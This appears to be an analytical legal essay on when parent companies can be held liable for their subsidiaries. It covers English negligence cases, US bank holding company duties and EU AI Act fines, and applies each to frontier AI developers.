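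The UK Supreme Court considered a parent company's liability for pollution in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019). Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care for Environmental and Human Rights Impacts* (2019) reports that 1,826 Zambians sued a mining company and its English parent, alleging that toxic discharges from the Nchanga copper mine had damaged their health and farms since 2005. The court ruled that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity, and that ownership alone does not create one. According to White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care*, the court declined to set fixed categories of cases in which a parent owes a duty because groups organize themselves in so many ways.

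The court did give examples, which Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* summarizes. A parent may be liable if its group guidelines contain a serious error, or if it takes steps to make subsidiaries follow them. It may also be liable if it claims to supervise its subsidiaries but does not. A false assurance can therefore create a duty the parent would not otherwise have had.

In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), about 42,500 Nigerians sued over leaks from oil pipelines operated by a Shell subsidiary. The lower courts dismissed the claim against the parent after what 39 Essex Chambers' *Liability of parent companies* calls a "mini-trial" of the evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously allowed it to continue. According to McCorquodale (2021), the important fact is how much the parent took part in management, not whether it had control, and group-wide safety standards can be relevant evidence.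 The court also confirmed that ordinary negligence law applies to parent companies, with no special test.

Only *Chandler* decided that a parent was liable. *Vedanta* was about whether English courts could hear the case, and it settled before a trial on liability, while *Okpabi* established only that the claim was arguable. Even so, the three cases suggest that English law takes a wider view of parents' involvement than the American operator test:

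| What Holdco does | Operator under *Bestfoods*? | Duty of care in England? |
|---|---|---|
| Owns Devco and approves its budget | No | No, without more |
| Issues a general safety policy | No | Possibly, if the policy has a serious flaw |
| Publicly claims to supervise Devco's safety but does not | Probably not | Possibly |
| Regularly gives Devco expert safety advice | Usually not | Probably, if Devco relies on it |
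| Orders a release through an employee with no job at Devco | Probably | Probably |

A duty of care is only the first part of a negligence claim, so the wider English rule does not necessarily make parents pay more often. Holdco can advise Devco carefully, owe a duty to the people affected and still win because it was not negligent. An operator under CERCLA cannot use that defense.

### The case for knowing nothing

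Critics object that under rules of this kind, a parent that hires safety experts and checks its subsidiary's work may become liable, while a parent that ignores the danger avoids liability. Hopkins advised parents to observe corporate formalities and to give anyone who works on a subsidiary's operations a position at the subsidiary. That advice is harmless if it only changes job titles, but it would be dangerous if a parent worried about liability removed the only people who understood the risk.

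The objection is strongest when liability is strict. In the judgment-proof example, Devco has $1 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. Suppose supervision by Holdco would cost nothing and halve that chance. The table shows the group's expected losses, assuming Devco is worth $1 billion to Holdco and becomes worthless after an accident.

| Rule | Holdco stays away | Holdco supervises carefully |
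|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole accident if Holdco supervises | $10 million | $50 million |
| Liability for Holdco only if it is negligent | $10 million | $5 million |
| Strict liability for Holdco whatever it does | $100 million | $50 million |

Under the first rule, Holdco loses $40 million by helping to prevent the accident. Under the negligence rule, it saves $5 million by helping, if it trusts courts to recognize careful supervision. The third rule gives it by far the strongest incentive to help, because it cannot avoid liability by staying uninvolved.

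The actual *Bestfoods* test is less harmful than the first row suggests, because parents can inspect plants, advise managers and set policies without becoming operators. The test discourages only the deepest involvement, but that could still matter in an emergency. The parent's lawyers might tell its best engineers to stay out even if they were the only people able to stop a dangerous model.

English law has a further answer to the objection. Under *Chandler*, a parent is responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew, so it cannot always protect itself by refusing to read safety reports. Under *Vedanta*, a parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiary risks liability even if it does not do so. But neither case imposes a general duty to supervise. A pure investment company that has no expertise, makes no promises and leaves its subsidiary alone would probably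 not be liable to the victims.

Few parents of frontier developers could remain completely ignorant of the models, because their own products depend on them. An executive who is about to put a model into a search engine or an office program will want to know what it can do. Such ignorance is more realistic for a passive owner, such as a holding company for a founder's investments.

### Evidence from polluting industries

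After *Bestfoods*, one commentator warned of "perverse incentives" to neglect environmental controls. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tested this prediction and found that toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants rose by 5% to 9% when parents gained stronger liability protection.

The decision affected some places more than others. In the working paper, Akey and Appel (2020) divided plants by the test local federal courts had used before 1998. About half were in regions where a parent could be liable because it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to do so. The rest were in regions where courts had required piercing the veil. Akey and Appel compared how ground pollution changed in the two groups, using data for 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They also made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants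 using the same chemicals.

Plants in the first group increased their ground pollution relative to the others, by about 17% where the parent was publicly traded. Plants without a parent showed no increase, which makes a local recession or a change in public attitudes a less likely explanation, since either should have affected them too. The increase came from the less creditworthy subsidiaries. This fits Shavell's theory, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

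The plants polluted more because they put less effort into prevention. Their production and employment hardly changed, but process improvements that reduce pollution became 15–17% less common, according to the working paper's introduction. The paper's detailed results give a range of 16–35%, apparently because they include separate estimates for publicly traded parents. The share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%.

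Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the oral argument, shares in companies with many affected plants gained roughly 0.8% to 1.5% more than shares in other companies. The decision itself brought no similar gain, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result.

*Bestfoods* weakened parent liability in the first group of regions but slightly strengthened it in the second, where courts now had to accept direct claims against parents as well as veil piercing. Some of the difference may therefore come from parents in the second group becoming more careful. Hopkins and Akey and Appel also classify the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, differently. Hopkins counts it among the courts that had been hard on parents, while Akey and Appel put it in the lenient group. This disagreement probably does not explain the result, because Akey and Appel found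 a significant increase whichever single region they left out.

### Small companies and dangerous work

Companies can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to smaller companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries where workers might develop serious diseases many years after exposure. A large company that gives such work to a small one can reduce the assets at risk, and the small company may have closed by the time anyone becomes ill. They compared the growth of small companies in safer and more dangerous industries after American liability rules became stricter in the early 1970s, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

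The study infers the motive from the pattern of growth, but small companies can multiply for other reasons, such as cheaper technology. Later evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* examined differences in state pollution laws and found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

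Texas tried to solve the problem by requiring oil and gas producers, from 2001, to buy bonds that would pay out if they failed to meet their environmental obligations. An operator with ten wells or fewer could post a bond of $25,000, while one with 100 or more needed $250,000. According to the American Economic Association, the price a producer paid for its bond depended on its finances and safety record, so a poor company with a bad record had to pay more to stay in business.

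Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how the chance to escape liability through bankruptcy had affected the industry. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

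A 2008 court ruling that exposed lenders to cleanup costs had a similar effect. The ruling made it harder for bankrupt companies to escape certain environmental debts. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that companies close to bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question reduced their pollution. Their lenders had money at stake and could pressure them, which are the two conditions Shavell set for extending liability.

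### How far the evidence applies to AI

Akey and Appel provide the most relevant evidence for AI groups because they studied parents and subsidiaries directly. Ringleb and Wiggins's study is more useful for predicting whether a group would move dangerous work into a smaller company, and Boomhower's is more useful for judging whether compulsory financial security would help. None of these researchers studied a technology that could cause a sudden disaster across many countries.

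Chemical plants release measurable amounts of waste every year, so researchers could detect a 5% change across thousands of plants. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a catastrophe might never happen or might happen once, so nobody could estimate the effect of a new liability rule by counting disasters. Researchers would have to look at safety spending or delayed model releases, which companies might change for many other reasons.

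Prevention also has different costs for AI developers. The chemical companies saved money on equipment without changing how much they produced. An AI developer that tests a model for another three months may lose customers to a competitor, and that loss could be much larger than the cost of the tests. Parent liability might therefore have a smaller effect on AI developers than on chemical plants, unless it applied to their competitors too.

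Frontier training requires enormous computing power, so small companies cannot take it over as easily as they could take over dangerous factory work. A large group would be more likely to use a thinly funded subsidiary of its own.

The Texas solution would be the hardest to copy on the same terms. Insurers had some basis for setting a price because they could study thousands of wells and estimate the cost of plugging one. They have no comparable record of AI disasters, and a $10 billion loss would be 40,000 times the largest of those standard bonds. A mandatory bond could cover smaller accidents and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but victims of a larger accident would still need a claim against a company with enough money to pay the rest.

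## Bank holding companies and the duty to support a subsidiary

US bank regulators can set requirements for a parent company before its bank gets into trouble. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that wants to control a bank needs permission from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It must then accept inspections, keep enough capital and be able to support the bank in a crisis. Few American laws make a parent as responsible for its subsidiary. Yet when large banks have failed, the government has recovered very little from their parents under the duty of support.

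### Why bank law reaches the parent

A bank's shareholders keep the profits of risky lending, but other people bear much of the loss if the bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally covers up to $250,000 of a customer's deposits at each bank, so most customers have little reason to check how careful their bank is. The whole banking industry finances the insurance fund, so it pays for one bank's mistakes.

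A holding company can make its bank riskier. Suppose it also owns a property developer, and has the bank lend to the developer at 4% when other lenders would charge 10%. The holding company profits if the buildings sell, but if they don't, the bank loses the money and the FDIC may have to repay its depositors. An examiner who looked only at the bank might not understand why it had made such a poor loan.

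Levitin's 2024 article *Samson's Toupée* argues more generally that limited liability is useful to the outside shareholders of a large company because they can trade their shares without investigating one another's wealth. A wholly owned subsidiary has only one shareholder and its shares do not trade, so protecting the parent from the subsidiary's debts brings few of these benefits. The same reasoning applies to Holdco and a wholly owned Devco.

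The Act is also meant to keep banking separate from other business. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), a rule on who controls a bank, lists this as one of the Act's two main purposes. The other is to make sure that whoever controls a bank has the money and skill to run it safely.

### Supervision and dealings between affiliates

A company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to become a bank holding company. Under the U.S. Code, an existing holding company also needs approval to acquire more than 5% of another bank's voting shares. The Federal Reserve considers the applicant's finances and managers, and can refuse one that is too weak.

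After approving a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group. It examines the holding company, collects regular financial reports and sets capital requirements, which limit how much of the business the company can fund with debt. It also restricts the group mostly to banking and other financial services. A supermarket chain therefore could not buy an ordinary bank and keep its shops, although it could buy a frontier AI developer.

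Regulating holding companies does not cover every bank, because banks are not required to have a holding company. Two of the three large banks whose failures led to emergency federal intervention in 2023 had none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024).

Other rules limit what a bank can do for its affiliates. Its loans to any one affiliate normally cannot exceed 10% of the bank's capital, and those to all affiliates together cannot exceed 20%. The affiliate must provide collateral, and the terms must be at least as good for the bank as those it would get from an unrelated borrower. Levitin thinks the Federal Reserve is often lax in enforcing these limits.

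A similar rule for AI groups would stop Devco from licensing its model to Saleco far below the market price, so more money would stay in the company that victims are most likely to sue. The rule would also have to limit dividends, because otherwise Holdco could take the money out.

### The source-of-strength duty and MCorp

Under bank law, a holding company is expected to be a source of strength for its banks. The Federal Reserve first used this idea when deciding applications. In 1984 it wrote a continuing duty to support subsidiary banks into its rules, and in 1987 it announced that a holding company that could help a failing bank but refused would generally be acting unsafely. The Bank Holding Company Act did not mention such a duty, so the Federal Reserve's power to enforce it was doubtful.

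MCorp, a Texas holding company with several troubled banks, became the test case for this duty. In 1988 the Federal Reserve ordered MCorp not to dissipate assets that it could use to support the banks, and sought a plan to give them new capital. MCorp filed for bankruptcy and asked the courts to stop the Federal Reserve's proceedings.

In 1990 the Fifth Circuit ruled for MCorp, holding that Congress had not given the Federal Reserve power to impose the duty. The court also reasoned that putting money into failing banks would waste MCorp's assets and harm its shareholders. Any duty of support raises this problem, because paying to support a subsidiary can weaken the parent, which has creditors of its own.

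The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1991, but only because the lower courts had no jurisdiction to interfere while the Federal Reserve's proceedings were under way. It did not decide whether a regulator could make a parent add capital. The Federal Reserve got some of what it wanted when MCorp put more money into its remaining banks, and it then withdrew its order in 1992.

Congress gave the duty a statutory basis in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The U.S. Code's *Source of strength* (2020) provides that federal regulators "shall require" a holding company to serve as a source of financial strength for its banks. If a bank's parent is not a holding company under the Act, regulators must require the same of that parent.

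Levitin points out that the statute defines financial strength as the "ability" to help a bank in distress, and does not expressly require the parent to help. The statute also directs regulators to write detailed rules, which they had not done by 2024. The duty may end once the bank has failed, since a closed bank is arguably no longer in distress.

### What the FDIC recovered

When a bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and can bring the bank's legal claims, including any against the parent company. Levitin studied the three largest bank failures of the 2008 crisis and the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The table shows everything the FDIC obtained from each parent's bankruptcy to settle its claims, whatever their legal basis.

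| Parent | FDIC's claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IndyMac Bancorp | More than $5 billion | $5.6 million |
| Washington Mutual, Inc. | No total given, but over $4 billion for tax items alone | $843.9 million from tax refunds |
| Colonial BancGroup | $1 billion | About $263 million in tax refunds and insurance money |
| SVB Financial Group | None filed | No recovery under the duty of support |

The larger sums came mostly from disputes over who owned tax refunds, and the duty of support contributed little or nothing. IndyMac's parent paid about 0.1% of the original claim. Colonial's parent had signed an agreement to support its bank, but the bankruptcy court found the promise to "assist" too vague to enforce. The court also objected that the agreement was with the Federal Reserve, when the bank's main regulator was the FDIC.

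These cases probably make the duty look weaker than it is, because they include only banks that failed. Regulators may have persuaded other parents to add capital in time to prevent a failure. Before the Bank of New England collapsed, regulators pressed its parent to contribute $500 million. The parent's bankruptcy trustee later sued to get the money back and settled for $140 million, which apparently left $360 million with the FDIC.

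Some later rules set specific obligations instead of a vague general duty. When regulators find a bank short of capital, they can demand a recovery plan that its parent guarantees, up to 5% of the bank's assets. For a bank with $20 billion in assets and a $3 billion shortfall, the parent would guarantee only $1 billion. The parent can refuse and let the regulators close the bank. Commercial firms may own a type of bank called an industrial loan company. The FDIC has long required the parents of these banks to agree to maintain their subsidiaries' capital before it will insure the deposits. In 2021 it made this a formal rule for new parents.

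A stricter system applies to the parents of the eight US banking groups that regulators class as globally systemically important because their failure could endanger the wider financial system. Each parent must maintain capital and long-term debt equal to at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets. If one of its banks is about to fail, the parent plans to use this money to rescue the bank and then go through bankruptcy alone. The parent's lenders would take the loss, so they have a reason to watch how much risk the group takes. Levitin considers this close to a real guarantee, although no rule expressly requires the rescue. In *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically Important Banks*, Mayer, a bankruptcy lawyer, criticizes regulators for approving the plans.

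Levitin wants Congress or regulators to make every holding company guarantee all its banks' debts. Lenders would then charge a parent more if its bank was reckless, even if examiners had not noticed. An AI law could copy this by making Holdco guarantee Devco's liabilities. Holdco's lenders might not be able to judge a model's dangers, but they would have a strong reason to ask about them.

### Banks that guarantee one another

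The cross-guarantee, which Congress enacted in 1989, makes insured banks liable for the FDIC's loss when another insured bank under the same control fails. The FDIC's *Waiver of Cross-Guarantee Liability* (2019) explains that they can also be liable for the cost of helping a bank in danger of failing. The FDIC does not have to prove that the other banks did anything wrong or that the group abused the corporate form.

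Suppose Holdco owns two banks, and the failure of one costs the FDIC $600 million. If the second has $900 million of its own funds, the FDIC can charge it the full $600 million, leaving it with $300 million. If the loss were $1.2 billion, charging the second bank the full amount could make it fail too, so collecting it all would make little sense. The FDIC can waive the liability.

The guarantee does not bind the holding company or affiliates that are not insured banks. If Holdco also owned an insurance company, that company would owe nothing. Holdco would lose money under the guarantee only because its second bank would be worth less.

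Copying this rule literally would do little for AI, because it would make developers in the same group liable for each other, and most groups have only one developer. A parent or a sales company is more likely to hold the money, but the rule would not cover either. An AI version would therefore have to cover affiliates that do not develop models.

### When a shareholder controls a bank

All the duties of a holding company depend on control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank or another company if it meets any one of three conditions:

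- it owns or can vote at least 25% of any class of the other company's voting securities;
- it controls the election of a majority of the directors;
- the Federal Reserve determines, after notice and the chance of a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

Congress added the third condition in 1970 because an investor could keep its stake at 24.9% and still direct a bank through contracts or personal connections. The Federal Reserve can find that an investor has a controlling influence even if the investor sometimes fails to get its way, and a federal appeals court has described the requirement as "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". But the U.S. Code presumes that a company with less than 5% of the votes does not have control.

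Investors with a voting stake between 5% and 25% once had to rely on scattered policy statements and earlier decisions to judge whether they had control. The 2020 rule replaced much of this guidance with presumptions. The larger an investor's voting stake, the fewer other ties it can have before the Federal Reserve presumes control. Relevant ties include board seats, contracts that restrict management, and business between the two companies. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020), an investor with at least a third of a company's total equity is normally presumed to control it, even if the investor has few votes. An investor can contest a presumption at a hearing.

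Some commenters on the proposed rule complained that its thresholds were too low and would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. Others feared that looser thresholds would give investors influence without responsibility. An AI law would raise the same disagreement, because large technology companies have paid for much of the independent developers' computing power.

### Microsoft and OpenAI under the bank test

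Microsoft's stake in OpenAI illustrates how the test would work, although OpenAI is not a bank and bank law does not govern the stake.

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of it, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI later announced up to $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, and Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI's 110B raise and says 'we're still good'* reports that Microsoft did not take part. If the full $110 billion went into new shares and nothing else changed, Microsoft's stake would have fallen to about 23%, whether or not the $730 billion includes the new money.

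Both figures describe an economic interest, which is a share of the company's value, but the 25% test concerns votes. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so a 27% economic interest does not give Microsoft 27% of the power to choose directors. But the test applies to each class of voting shares separately, so Microsoft would meet it if it held all of a small class that could elect just one director.

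If Microsoft had between 5% and 25% of the votes, the result would depend on its other ties to OpenAI. Microsoft's revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to the annual filing cited in Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). The permitted share of business falls as the voting stake rises (Covington, *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule*, 2020). The table applies those limits, assuming that the whole $24.1 billion counts as an expense for OpenAI.

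| Microsoft's share of the votes | Business that triggers the presumption of control | Annual expenses OpenAI would need to stay below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 9.9% | 10% of OpenAI's revenue or expenses | More than $241 billion |
| 10% to 14.9% | 5% | More than $482 billion |
| 15% to 24.9% | 2% | More than $1.2 trillion |

OpenAI spends far less than $241 billion a year, so the Federal Reserve would presume control in all three cases. Microsoft could reply that the Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and that OpenAI has become more independent. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud company. But the Foundation's power would not rule out control by Microsoft, because under bank law two companies can control a third at the same time.

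If Microsoft had less than 5% of the votes, the law would instead presume that it did not control OpenAI. The Federal Reserve could still try to prove a controlling influence from the contracts and the size of the investment, but it would have a much harder case. The one-third limit on total equity would not help the Federal Reserve, since both 23% and 27% are below it.

If OpenAI were a bank and Microsoft were found to control it, Microsoft would have to obtain approval as a holding company, stand ready to support OpenAI, and either give up most of its software business or sell down its stake. Under SB 53, by contrast, calling Microsoft an affiliate would only add its revenue to OpenAI's, and OpenAI is already a large developer without it. A broad definition of control is easier to justify for counting revenue than for making an investor pay.

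### Double liability before 1933

Shareholders in American banks were once personally liable when their banks failed. Under the double-liability rule, a shareholder could lose what he had paid for his shares and then owe up to their par value (the amount printed on the share certificate). The rule applied to national banks from the 1860s. Many states imposed it on the banks they chartered, and Colorado imposed triple liability. Congress repealed the national rule for new shares in 1933, when it created deposit insurance.

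Investors could not avoid assessments on bank shares by owning the shares through a holding company. Levitin cites *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), in which the Supreme Court made a holding company's shareholders pay the assessment on its bank shares without requiring proof of fraud.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter, Korteweg and Koudijs, 2021) tested whether such rules made banks safer. It compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression, matching banks of similar size in neighboring states with different rules. The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability than among similar banks under the stricter rules.

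The states might have differed in other ways, such as the health of local farms, so the researchers also looked at national banks, which had the same liability rules everywhere. If the local economy explained the result, national banks should have shown a similar difference across the state border, but the result held up after this comparison. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) was less favorable to the rule, finding that double liability was associated with lower risk in calm periods but not during widespread financial distress.

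The rule was less reliable as a source of money. *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (Macey and Miller, 1992) found that receivers of failed national banks collected only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Many shareholders were individuals, and the same crisis had ruined some of them. A large parent company would be easier to find and more likely to be able to pay.

Double liability would encourage precaution more at some AI developers than at others. In the earlier example, a company subject to strict liability buys the $30 million precaution only if it has at least $6 billion at stake. Suppose Holdco has put $3.5 billion into Devco and must pay the same amount again if Devco fails. The group then stands to lose $7 billion, so it buys the precaution. If Holdco has put in only $1 billion, the group stands to lose $2 billion and does not buy it. Holdco could also choose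 to invest the smaller amount to reduce its exposure, unless the law set a minimum.

### Licenses, capital and examiners

The bank rules depend on powers that AI regulators mostly lack. A bank cannot open without a charter, and regulators can close it, so a parent may sign a guarantee it would rather avoid. Under SB 53, a developer needs no permission to train or release a model, so California has no approval to withhold if a parent refuses to support the developer.

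Capital rules would also be hard to transfer from banks to AI developers. A bank's main risks appear in its accounts as loans and securities, and regulators have long records of how often borrowers default. A developer's accounts show its computers and debts, but not the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon. A regulator could still require a fixed amount of capital, such as $6 billion, but would have no good way of showing that this was better than $2 billion or $20 billion.

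Bank examiners can watch a parent and its bank for years and ask for more capital as loans go bad. The Federal Reserve had time to bring its case against MCorp while some of the group's banks were still open. An AI disaster might use up a developer's assets in a day, so an order to add money afterward would come too late. The developer's parent would need to have signed an enforceable guarantee, or set money aside, before the model was released.

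The greatest difference between banks and AI groups is deposit insurance. The FDIC has a direct financial interest in preventing bank failures, and after a failure it acts for everyone as a single, experienced creditor. The victims of an AI disaster might be thousands of strangers with separate lawyers. This makes bank law harder to copy for AI groups, but it also strengthens the case for making a parent pay. Most depositors get their money back from the FDIC even if the parent contributes nothing, whereas AI victims have no such fund.

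Supervision can also fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed even though it had a regulated holding company with about $2.1 billion on deposit at the bank. Examiners of AI developers would have less experience than bank examiners and would be judging a technology that changes much faster than banking does.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

Several proposals would give AI regulators some of the powers that bank regulators have. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested a supervisor with enforcement powers and possibly licenses for frontier developers, and cited banking as one of the industries that already require licenses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should regulate large developers as companies, because a test based on a single model can miss risks that arise elsewhere in the business.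 Bank supervisors likewise examine the whole company.

More recently, the FRONTIER Act would have government-licensed assessors examine the largest developers, and New York has put its AI office inside its financial regulator. Representative Jayapal's plan for renewable federal charters is even closer to bank law. Her ban on owning both AI systems and the computing infrastructure they run on resembles the separation of banking from commerce, although its purpose is different. None of these measures requires a parent company to support a developer it owns.

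Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, criticized the licensing proposal, warning that restricting powerful models to approved companies would concentrate power in them and weaken the open research that helps outsiders find dangers. Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that regulators had the technical knowledge to run a licensing system well, and thought licensing could protect established companies from competition.

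A guarantee from the parent avoids some of these objections because it would not require a regulator to judge whether a model was safe. But it would also make it harder for independent start-ups to compete. Holdco could sign a $10 billion guarantee for Devco at little immediate cost, while a start-up would have to find an insurer or investor willing to do the same. A law could spare the start-up by demanding the guarantee only from developers with a controlling parent, but then people harmed by the start-up would have no one else to pay them.

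## The EU AI Act and fines on whole corporate groups

European Union law can make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's offense even if the parent never signed a guarantee. When companies that act as a single business break EU competition law, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can treat them as one offender, called an undertaking. It can then base the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover (sales revenue) and collect the fine from the parent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission fine suppliers of general-purpose AI models, but it is unclear whether the maximum depends on one company's turnover or the whole group's. For a small laboratory in a very large group, the maximum could be €15 million or several billion euros.

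### The provider of a model

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, an annotated copy of the fining rule, defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency "or other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough threshold for general-purpose models of 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of California's threshold for frontier models. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

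SB 53 regulates the company that trained a model, whereas the AI Act regulates the "provider", the company that brings the model to market under its own name. These may be different companies when a group divides the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (general-purpose AI models) summarizes the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on who counts as the provider. If Devco develops a model and places it on the EU market, Devco is the provider. If Devco develops the model for Saleco, and Saleco places it on the market, Saleco is the provider. Uploading a model to another company's online repository does not make the repository's owner the provider.

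When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the member that coordinates the work, though it can be the consortium itself, according to LexBlog. If Devco builds a model with a chip maker and a university, and Devco coordinates the work, the Commission would normally seek the documents and any fine from Devco. The chip maker would not become a provider just by contributing most of the computing power.

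The guidelines also close the gap that Devco and Saleco could exploit in California by splitting a training run. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), explains that later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. If Saleco adds 5 × 10^25 operations to Devco's 8 × 10^25 on Devco's behalf, Devco remains the provider of the finished model. If Saleco does the work on its own account, it becomes the provider of a new model once it uses more than a third of the original computing power. Saleco's share is 62.5% of the original, so it would qualify, but its duties would cover only its own modification.

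Holdco can still influence which subsidiary becomes the provider. It could have Devco put Devco's name on the model and license it to Saleco for a small fee, or have Devco develop the model under contract and let Saleco launch it under Saleco's name. If only the provider's own turnover counts, this choice could affect the maximum fine. The European Commission describes the guidelines as its interpretation of the act and a guide to enforcement, but they do not bind the courts.

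### The undertaking in competition law

Competition lawyers have dealt for decades with groups that divide their work. In competition law, an undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status or source of funding. It can consist of several companies, or of companies and the person who controls them, if they act as one unit in the market.

In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), subsidiaries of a Dutch chemicals group had joined a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin for animal feed. The Commission fined the subsidiaries and the group's top company about €21 million, jointly and severally. The top company argued that the subsidiaries had run their own commercial policy, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine. It ruled that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares can exercise decisive influence over it, and that the Commission may presume the parent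 does so unless it proves that the subsidiary decided its own conduct independently.

The Commission does not have to prove that the parent ordered the cartel or knew about it. Under the American rule in *Bestfoods*, by contrast, ownership alone never makes a parent liable. If Holdco owned only 73% of Devco, as in the earlier example, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would need evidence of Holdco's influence, such as its power to appoint Devco's board or its instructions to Devco's managers.

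*Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021) extended liability in the opposite direction, from a parent to its subsidiary. The Commission had fined the German carmaker Daimler for its part in a truck cartel. Sumal, a Spanish company that had bought two trucks, claimed about €22,000 in damages from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary, which the Commission had not fined. The Court of Justice allowed such claims if the parent and subsidiary belong to the same economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement. Selling the trucks whose prices the cartel affected would be enough, but a Daimler subsidiary in an unrelated business would not have to pay.

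If Holdco agreed with a competitor to raise the price of access to their models, Saleco's customers could therefore sue Saleco, but not Holdco's supermarket chain. The ruling would not help someone injured by a model, because it concerns damages for breaches of competition law.

### From cartels to data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits fines for the most serious breaches to €20 million or 4% of an undertaking's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to its preamble, authorities should give "undertaking" the same meaning as in competition law.

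In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. The company argued that the authority first had to trace the offense to a particular manager. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that the authority could fine the company directly, as long as the company had acted intentionally or negligently. It also confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

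*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers for too long. ILVA belonged to a larger retail group, and prosecutors took the group's turnover into account in seeking a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000). The trial court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice ruled that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. It added that a court should also consider the undertaking's economic capacity when deciding whether a particular fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

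Neither ruling made a parent company liable for the fine. The group's turnover raised the maximum fine, but the company that had mishandled the data still had to pay. Under competition law, the Commission can also hold the parent liable.

### Whose turnover counts

The AI Act's two main rules on fines are worded differently. Article 99 mostly concerns national fines over AI systems. For most violations, it sets a maximum of €15 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, if that is higher. Article 101 covers the European Commission's fines on model providers. It sets a maximum of 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher, and does not mention undertakings in that limit.

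Suppose a laboratory with a turnover of €200 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €300 billion:

| Turnover that counts | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's: €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| The group's: €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The percentage raises the maximum fine only when turnover exceeds €500 million, where 3% equals €15 million. On the narrow reading, the laboratory could more than double its sales without increasing its maximum fine.

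The laboratory would argue that "their" turnover means the providers' own. The act defines a provider as a person or body, not a corporate group, and the legislature used "undertaking" in Article 99 but not in Article 101. Courts are also reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its wording.

The Commission can reasonably reply that offenders under Article 99 can include individuals and public bodies with no turnover, so the drafters had to single out undertakings there. Almost all model providers are businesses, so the drafters may have thought the word unnecessary in Article 101. The narrow reading also produces odd results. If another subsidiary in the same group sold a recruitment program that broke the act, its maximum fine could be €9 billion, while the laboratory's would be only €15 million, even if the laboratory had ignored signs that its model could help someone build a biological weapon.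 The group could also keep the laboratory's turnover low by having it charge affiliates very little.

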